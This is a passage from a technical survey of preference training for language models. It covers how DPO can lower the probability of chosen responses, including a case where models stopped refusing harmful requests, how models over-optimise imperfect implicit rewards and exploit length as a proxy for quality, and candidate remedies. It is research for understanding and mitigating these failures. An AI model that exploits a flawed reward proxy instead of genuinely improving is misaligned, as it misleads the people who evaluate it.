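Training can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely. Suppose the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.20, the rejected response with 0.10, and all other responses with a combined 0.70. After training, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.001 and 0.949. The log ratio of chosen to rejected has risen from 0.7 to 3.9, so the loss has fallen, but the chosen response is a quarter as likely as before. Probabilities of about 0.294, 0.006 and 0.70 would give the same ratio and loss. If the chosen and rejected responses are the only refusals, the refusal rate falls from 30 to 5 per cent in the first outcome and stays at 30 per cent in the second.

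Which outcome training reaches depends on how the push on one response affects the other. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. When training on a single pair, a small step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle.$$

The first term comes from raising the chosen response's probability, and the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability. The chosen response loses probability when the second term is larger, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g_l$ to be longer than $g_w$. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.6 units and the rejected one's falls by 2.4, so the margin still grows by 1.8.

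### Tests with a single token

Earlier papers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, training with many examples or long responses, or the SFT phase that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations with a much simpler task, in which each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short SFT phase, they trained on a single prompt for 100 steps, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected response. They made ten runs for each pair of tokens and kept only those in which the loss fell at every step.

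| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no"; also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no"; also "yes" and "Yeah" |
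| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants differ from the chosen token only in capital letters or a leading space, so a shift towards them hardly matters. When the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. The chosen token also lost probability in models that had skipped SFT and in models trained with IPO, although the falls in Gemma with IPO were only 0.01 and 0.03. Therefore, none of the causes proposed earlier is necessary for displacement, though more training examples can make it worse.

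The table shows the largest fall between any two points in each run, and some of these falls were temporary. In OLMo, training for "No" over "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". In the DPO runs that began with SFT, tokens with the opposite meaning were no longer among the three that gained the most probability by step 25 in any of the three models. The refusal experiment lasted only about a dozen updates, so it is unclear whether refusals would have recovered with more training.

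### Why similar responses make it worse

To choose a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit is the inner product of the model's last-layer activation $\mathbf h$ and a vector for that token, called its unembedding. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

DPO on a one-token pair moves $\mathbf h$ in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out, and the remainder can favour an unrelated token. Suppose the first coordinate of an invented vocabulary stands for negativity and the second for time, so that "No" is $(1,0)$, "Never" is $(2,1)$ and "Yes" is $(-1,0)$. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is $(-1,-1)$. Moving $\mathbf h$ by that amount lowers the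 score of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The update makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

Real unembeddings have a similar geometry. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it.

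Razin and colleagues also prove that, in the one-token case, the chosen token cannot lose probability if $\mathbf h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change. Activation steering instead changes the activations and leaves the unembeddings fixed. In the same analysis, fixing the unembeddings removes a term that always pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues did not study steering, but nothing in their analysis suggests that a steering vector trained only on the margin would avoid displacement.

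For longer responses, the activations at every token matter too. Let $\mathbf h^w_k$ be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $\mathbf h^l_j$ the corresponding activation for the $j$-th token of the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k\mathbf h^w_k,\ \sum_j\mathbf h^l_j\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k\mathbf h^w_k\Big\|^2.$$

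The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with the sign reversed. It is zero if the two sums are equal, negative if they are perpendicular, and positive if they point in the same direction and the rejected response's sum is longer. The theory predicts more displacement as the score rises.

The score simplifies the full expression, in which each inner product between activations has its own coefficient, which can be negative. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because more than 69 per cent of them were positive on average in their models and datasets. Their theory also treats every activation as a separate trainable quantity and describes only the immediate effect of a training step.

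Even so, CHES scores predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by their CHES scores and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, nor the similarity of the two responses' final activations predicted displacement.

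Length may explain part of the score's success. Activations for different responses nearly always have positive inner products, so a long rejected response raises the score by adding more terms. The rival measures did not include the difference in length. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that corrects for length, and pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

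### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, observed that every type of response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including rephrasings of the chosen one. They set out to find which outputs had become more likely instead.

Their explanation is a property of softmax that they call the squeezing effect. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of token $l$ by gradient descent on the scores, with step size $\eta$. The scores change by

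$$\Delta z_l=-\eta(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,\pi_i\quad(i\neq l),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the current probability of token $i$. Every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most likely token gains the most. The table shows the effect of one large step ($\eta=2$) on four tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
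| After pushing down D | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| After pushing down A | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Token D had a probability of only 0.01, yet pushing it down raised A's probability by 0.15, almost all of which came from B and C. When the rejected token was the most likely one, the probability it lost went to the other tokens.

To test this in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. At each position in the chosen response, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token. Over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, the sum of these log-probabilities rose from $-113$ to $-63$. It rose faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had during SFT.

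Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could also explain why some models start to repeat themselves after preference training. As a model assigns more probability to its most likely next token, sampling produces less variety and can more easily repeat the same phrases. The rise in log-probability fits this explanation, but it is not a measurement of repetition.

The squeezing effect does not fully explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues point out that in the simple model behind the effect, where activations are fixed, the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs the side effects of pushing down the rejected one. The chosen token loses probability only when the activations can also change. Squeezing describes where the probability tends to go, while the similarity of the two responses helps explain why the chosen one loses it, so the two accounts are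 compatible.

Later papers report similar patterns in other settings. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), chosen and rejected programs both became less likely during DPO, but the chosen ones did not during SFT. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds the squeezing effect when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that the model already separates from the chosen response. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but the paper argues that the reduction is often too small.

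### Filtering pairs or protecting the chosen response

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies on the refusal task. One kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Another added a term to the loss that rewards the chosen response's likelihood, as SFT does:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The third used different data, pairing one refusal with one non-refusal from SORRY-Bench, which includes human-labelled responses from a range of models.

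| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |

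Filtering raised refusals more than the likelihood term did, even though the chosen responses still lost probability. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. The likelihood term helps keep the exact wording of one refusal from losing probability, but DPO still lowers the probability of the other refusal in the pair. In the worked example, holding the chosen response at 0.20 while the rejected one falls to 0.001 would still cut the total probability of refusing from 0.30 to 0.201 if the probability lost by the rejected response went to harmful answers.

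These comparisons did not hold everything else fixed. Training on the human-labelled pairs used a learning rate one-fifth as large. The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, so one pass through it would take far fewer updates than a pass through all the data. Fewer updates might explain why the model was damaged less, but not why its refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

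In the worked example with $\beta=0.1$, the outcome in which the chosen response's probability falls to 0.05 lowers the DPO loss by about 0.15. That fall also adds $1.39\lambda$ to the likelihood term, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 0.11 to make the outcome worse than no training. Razin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its effect on refusals, using 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the chosen response only when it becomes less likely than under the reference model. It replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

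$$M_\theta-\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big).$$

In the worked example, the margin grows by 3.22 and the penalty is $1.39\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 2.3 makes the harmful outcome score worse than no training. The alternative outcome, where the chosen response rises to 0.294, incurs no penalty. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that giving the chosen response more weight in this way pushes its probability up, but the refusal experiment did not include DPO-Positive among its remedies. Like the likelihood term, DPO-Positive protects only the chosen response and does not directly affect where the rejected response's probability goes.

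### Pairs from the model itself

Ren and Sutherland argue that on-policy pairs, which the model being trained has generated, should reduce the squeezing effect. Off-policy pairs come from people or other models, so the model might almost never produce the rejected response. An on-policy rejected response is usually more likely to begin with, so it is more like token A in the table than token D.

The refusal experiment shows that using on-policy pairs is not enough to prevent the collapse. The original pairs, all on-policy, caused it, while the off-policy pairs with human labels did not. A model that already refuses most harmful requests will often generate two refusals, and training on such pairs can cause the collapse. The result suggests that a clear difference between the two responses mattered more here than where they came from. It does not show that off-policy data are better in general,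 because the human-labelled pairs also differed in content.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses would no longer be unlikely when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this model won only 47 per cent of comparisons against one trained in the usual way. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3. After six epochs, it won 67 and 54 per cent, respectively.

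### When displacement is harmless

Some loss of probability may be hard to avoid. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument from a 2024 paper by Rafailov, Hejna and others. If the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0.$$

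Any change to the model's probabilities must then lower the average. The argument is weaker for a finite set of responses that raters selected. The chosen responses did become more likely with the likelihood term.

The harm from displacement depends on which responses gain probability. A model can word a refusal or a friendly answer in many ways, so shifting probability from one good wording to another does little harm. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement and think it is common in general instruction-following, where DPO has often improved models. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is likely to do harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning.

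The log-probability of the chosen response is therefore a poor guide to whether training has done harm. For Llama, it fell by an average of 48, making the chosen refusals about $10^{21}$ times less likely, yet the model still refused a third of the requests. Sampling new responses and counting the refusals is a more direct test.

Much of the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood may also come from a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, according to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026). In that paper, adding a regularisation term to DPO kept the likelihood about the same throughout training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead looks for losses that prevent displacement by design, and lists eleven earlier papers that report the problem.

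There is less evidence on newer models. The models in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which dates from 2024, and the refusal collapse occurred in two 2024 models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may respond differently, but when generating its own training data, a model that refuses more reliably will also produce more pairs in which both responses are refusals.

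## Summaries that get worse as preference training goes on

The refusal experiment compared models before and after training, so it could not show when the damage began. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tracked output quality during training on a summarisation task. Quality rose and then fell, often before the model had seen every preference pair once.

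### The curve for a separate reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured this pattern in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as their measure of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

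For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The slope is $a-b-b\log d$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is at $d=2.7$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 and the reward is 1.36. The reward is 1 at a KL of 1, 0.98 at a KL of 25, and about zero at a KL of 55. The peak's position depends heavily on the constants, and lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves it to a KL of about 20. Gao and colleagues do not trust the formula near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

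In their runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It ended training at a smaller KL but did not raise the gold score at any given KL, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Training on four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but making four passes through the same comparisons did no better than making one.

Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It peaked at a far smaller KL than reinforcement learning. Two methods at the same KL may therefore have optimised by very different amounts, which complicates comparing DPO with IPO, or training with steering, at equal KL.

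### Three losses on Reddit posts

Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset of Reddit posts with about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They ran SFT on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO, IPO or SLiC for one epoch at seven values of $\beta$. SLiC uses a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\beta M_\theta)$, which pushes a pair's margin up to $1/\beta$ but, unlike IPO, doesn't pull it back down if it goes higher. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

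For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. A smaller $\beta$ let the model move further from the reference, often past the peak. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept growing. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The exact peak is uncertain because each run was evaluated at only a few checkpoints.

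SLiC declined much as DPO did, even though its loss stops rewarding a wider margin between the two responses once the margin reaches a finite value. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without the infinite margins that DPO's loss favours when labels are unanimous. IPO over-optimised less and ended at a lower KL for the same $\beta$. This is consistent with its fixed target for the margin, though the same $\beta$ may not give an equally strong penalty under different losses.

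Smaller models fared worse. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values, and its summaries began to get worse almost immediately. The largest model's summaries declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a larger language model peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while they changed the size of the language model. In DPO one network serves as both, so a larger language model is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models had done better in the earlier experiments too.

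The formula from RLHF fitted the new curves when win rate replaced the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show that the formula needs its logarithm. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma-2-2B, on the Helpful and Harmless data.

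### Training statistics that miss the decline

A developer could not tell from the loss alone when to stop training. DPO defines an implicit reward for each response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and a developer can check how often it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries, and there was no visible relationship within each model size. The loss predicted win rate no better than this accuracy did. The likelihood of the chosen responses was also a poor guide, because win rate first rose and then fell as that likelihood dropped.

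Rafailov and colleagues computed these statistics on held-out posts, so the decline is not overfitting in the textbook sense, which would mean a higher loss on new pairs. A model can keep ranking new pairs correctly while its summaries get worse, because ranking only involves the two responses in each pair, whereas the model can write any response. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

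*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes DPO's problem as overfitting to the training set and reserves the term "reward over-optimisation" for methods that query a reward model on newly generated responses. The mechanisms differ, but memorisation is a weak explanation for a decline that starts within the first epoch, before the model has seen any pair twice.

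### What the pairs leave open

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can be wrong in the same way. Training fits that reward to the preference pairs, but the same network also sets the probability of every other response. If the reward is too high for a kind of summary that isn't in any pair, the model writes more of them, and nothing in the data corrects the error.

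The 92,000 pairs cover very few of the possible summaries. Each pair constrains only one difference between two log-probability ratios, whereas a single post has about $10^{235}$ possible 50-token summaries with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Fixing the ratio between two responses can leave nearly all the probability on a third, as in the three-response example for IPO. DPO allows this too, for example when the labels for a pair conflict.

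To see the effect of this freedom, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation. A small recurrent network chose from three options three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. They ran SFT on three of the sequences and then trained on one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, at every $\beta$ they tried. The DPO results varied a lot between runs, and in some the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. The experiment shows that the loss permits this failure, but not how often a language model will generalise so badly.

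Poor coverage may not be the whole explanation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Tang and others that compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs, with online training, which samples new responses from the current model. Both over-optimised, but offline training reduced quality more, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference.

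Nguyen and colleagues instead blame the way DPO applies its penalty. For small margins, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)\approx\log 2-\tfrac12\beta M_\theta+\tfrac18\beta^2M_\theta^2.$$

The second term pushes the margin up and the third holds it back. If the responses come from the current model, the average gradient of the third term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term acts like the RLHF penalty. With responses from the reference model, this is true only while the two models are close, so the third term becomes a less reliable restraint as the current model moves away from the reference. In a four-response example, the two gradients diverged as $\beta$ fell and could point in opposing directions.

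Their remedy gives a pair of responses more weight when the current model is more likely than the reference model to produce them. It caps the weight so that a few pairs don't dominate. They report less over-optimisation, especially at small $\beta$, without having to generate new text.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Over-optimisation requires some feature that raises the implicit reward without improving the response. Length is an obvious candidate, both because raters often prefer longer answers and because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1 relative to the reference model, a 40-token summary gains 4 and an 80-token summary gains 8. An earlier study by Park and others, which Rafailov and colleagues cite, found that DPO models wrote longer and longer responses during training, while their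 win rate eventually stopped improving.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the implicit reward length alone could account for. They sampled responses to held-out posts and fitted a line to

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\epsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\epsilon$ is whatever length does not explain. Length explained far more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest features that separate chosen from rejected responses. If so, a steering vector, with only a few thousand adjustable values, might be especially prone to picking up length, but they did not test steering.

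Length cannot explain the whole decline. Quality fell most at large KL budgets, but dependence on length was strongest at small ones. Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length. Its length-corrected win rates were higher, but it still over-optimised, perhaps more than it had without the penalty. A model prevented from using one shortcut may find others.

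Other methods have reduced length more successfully. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss counts the extra tokens in longer responses, and reports outputs 10 to 40 per cent shorter with better performance. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) combines corrections for bad labels, over-optimisation and length. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the combination had a higher length-controlled win rate than plain DPO or any of the three corrections alone. This result also suggests that length and over-optimisation are partly separate problems.

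### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too lenient towards responses that the reference model rarely produces. Let $z=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The KL penalty charges for $\log z$, which grows slowly. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which charges for $z$ itself. The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), changes one function in the DPO loss:

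$$\mathcal L_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big)\big],\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

DPO has $\phi(z)=\log z$. The full method also caps the difference inside $\sigma$.

Suppose the reference model produces a certain response once in 1,000 tries, and the estimated reward for that response is 1 higher than for any other. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum under the KL penalty produces it 96 per cent of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 0.9 per cent. If the estimate is right, $\chi$PO misses most of the possible gain. But the data probably contain few examples of such a rare response, so the estimate may well be wrong, in which case the KL-regularised model produces the response nearly every time because of an error.

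The theory makes this precise with a coverage coefficient, $C^\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability one half has a coefficient of 2, while one that always gives the 1-in-1,000 response has a coefficient of 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ preference pairs, $\chi$PO's shortfall against any policy $\pi$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$. Given enough pairs, $\chi$PO can therefore perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if the best policy is well covered.

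The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the paired responses come from the reference model, that the language model can represent the optimum of the new objective, and that differences in implicit reward are bounded. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of the target policy, which nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues have no way to choose it from the data. They also prove that no method can offer such a guarantee for general preferences, which can include cycles. Adding an SFT term to DPO does not provide the guarantee for realistic language models either, although such a term did prevent the fall in refusals.

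Their experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarisation task, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | DPO, per cent | $\chi$PO, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

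DPO's collapse at the smaller $\beta$ fits the gradient formula, since a pair's margin must grow ten times as large before the pair's weight falls to the same level.

At the best setting for each method, the difference is well within the margin of error, so $\chi$PO did not produce better summaries than a well-tuned DPO run. However, poor settings did much less damage to $\chi$PO. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the two at the same $\beta$, where $\chi$PO has a stronger penalty by construction and stays closer to the reference model. $\chi$PO still lost quality after four epochs at $\beta=0.05$, so the guarantee does not make long training safe in practice.

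### Larger models and online training

Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models above 6.9 billion parameters. The trend in their results suggests that larger models would over-optimise less, but three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for this.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger experiment on reward models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further from the reference brings no more true reward. Raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent, so collecting more data raises this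 limit slowly. The measured gains fitted this form well, although $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train it, so the result describes the limits of the preference data but does not show how DPO behaves at that scale.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) presents a family of models, including one with 70 billion parameters. It reports tests of offline DPO with different values of $\beta$, learning rates and batch sizes, as well as tests of online and length-normalised versions. It scores each setting by the change in average benchmark results from the SFT model. These scores help to choose a setting, but finding the peak of an over-optimisation curve also requires measuring the KL divergence at several points in training.

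Online training has a clearer theoretical advantage, because the model gets feedback on the responses it has started to produce. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, on turning requests about sound into equaliser settings. DPO often failed to produce the required format when $\beta$ was low. GRPO always kept to the format, even with no KL penalty, because every badly formatted response received a reward of −1. But a program can check a format perfectly, so this test gave the model no flawed proxy to exploit.

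When the feedback comes from a learned reward model, online training can still over-optimise. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and optimising against it. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach, though it left less freedom to optimise.

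## One steering vector, three training objectives

In the summarisation experiments, training could adjust every weight in the model. A preference loss can also do badly when it trains only a steering vector, which has just a few thousand numbers to adjust. To compare objectives, Wu and colleagues trained vectors for the same concepts at the same layers with SFT, BiPO and RePS. BiPO, the loss closest to DPO, scored far below the other two. Wu and colleagues suspect that its vectors changed the model too little, which is the opposite of the problem in the summarisation experiments.

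### How AxBench scores a steered answer

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark used in this comparison, which measures how well a method can work a given concept into a model's answers. The benchmark has four sets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A typical concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Each concept has 144 training examples. Half contain answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and the other half contain the Gemma model's usual answers to other instructions.

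For the test, the steered model answers ten new instructions at each of 14 steering factors. A judge model gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$s=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. Five of the instructions determine the best factor for each concept, and the reported score comes from the other five.

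A fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores zero, as does a string of casino words that doesn't answer the question. A low overall score can therefore mean that the vector changed the model either too little or too much.

In the first round of results, prompting and fine-tuning beat the steering methods. Prompting averaged 0.894 over the four sets, LoReFT 0.741 and LoRA 0.615. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, though only for 20 concepts per set on the smaller model. The best steering method was ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and adding a concept, and it averaged 0.543. DiffMean averaged 0.239, and a plain steering vector trained with SFT averaged 0.026. The steering methods scored lower even though they could use the best of 14 factors for each concept, while prompting and fine-tuning had no factor to tune. For every steering method, a larger factor made the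 answers less relevant to the instruction.

### What each loss rewards

Wu and colleagues needed preference pairs, so they took the 72 instructions whose answers included the concept and generated an ordinary answer to each. Let $y^c$ be the answer with the concept, $y$ the ordinary answer, $p$ the original model and $p_{\alpha v}$ the model with $\alpha\mathbf v$ added at one layer. SFT uses only the answer with the concept:

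$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log p_{\alpha v}(y^c\mid x).$$

BiPO uses both answers and compares each with its probability under the original model:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BiPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(d\,\beta M_{dv})\big],\qquad M_{dv}=\log\frac{p_{dv}(y^c\mid x)}{p(y^c\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{dv}(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

The direction $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. With $d=1$, the loss is the DPO loss, except that training adjusts the vector and keeps the weights fixed. With $d=-1$, training subtracts the vector and rewards the ordinary answer over the one with the concept. The reference model is the same model without the vector, so training needs only one copy of the model.

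RePS, short for reference-free preference steering, builds on SimPO, a preference loss that replaces the log ratios with the average log-probability per token. When training adds the vector, the quantity it tries to increase is

$$\Delta^+=\frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_{\alpha v}(y^c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\alpha v}(y\mid x),$$

$$\beta^+=\max\big(\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y^c\mid x),\,1\big).$$

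The first term rewards a higher probability for the answer with the concept, and the second rewards a lower probability for the ordinary answer. The weight $\beta^+$ increases as the probability the original model assigns to the concept answer decreases. RePS uses the original model's probabilities only to set this weight, and no term penalises moving away from them.

For the opposite direction, RePS does not subtract the vector. It removes whatever positive amount of that direction the activation already contains:

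$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h-\frac{\max(0,\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf v)}{\|\mathbf v\|^2}\,\mathbf v.$$

With this edit, a second quantity $\Delta^-$ has the same form as $\Delta^+$ but with the two answers swapped. The full loss is $-\mathbb E[\log\sigma(\Delta^+)+\log\sigma(\Delta^-)]$.

An invented example shows how the first half of RePS can be very nearly SFT. Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long, and the original model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of $-50$ and the answer with the concept $-150$. Then $\beta^+$ is 100, so the formula, taken literally, pushes the concept answer up 100 times as hard as it pushes the ordinary answer down. $\Delta^+$ starts at $-149.5$, and the push would weaken only once the model could reproduce the concept answer almost word for word.

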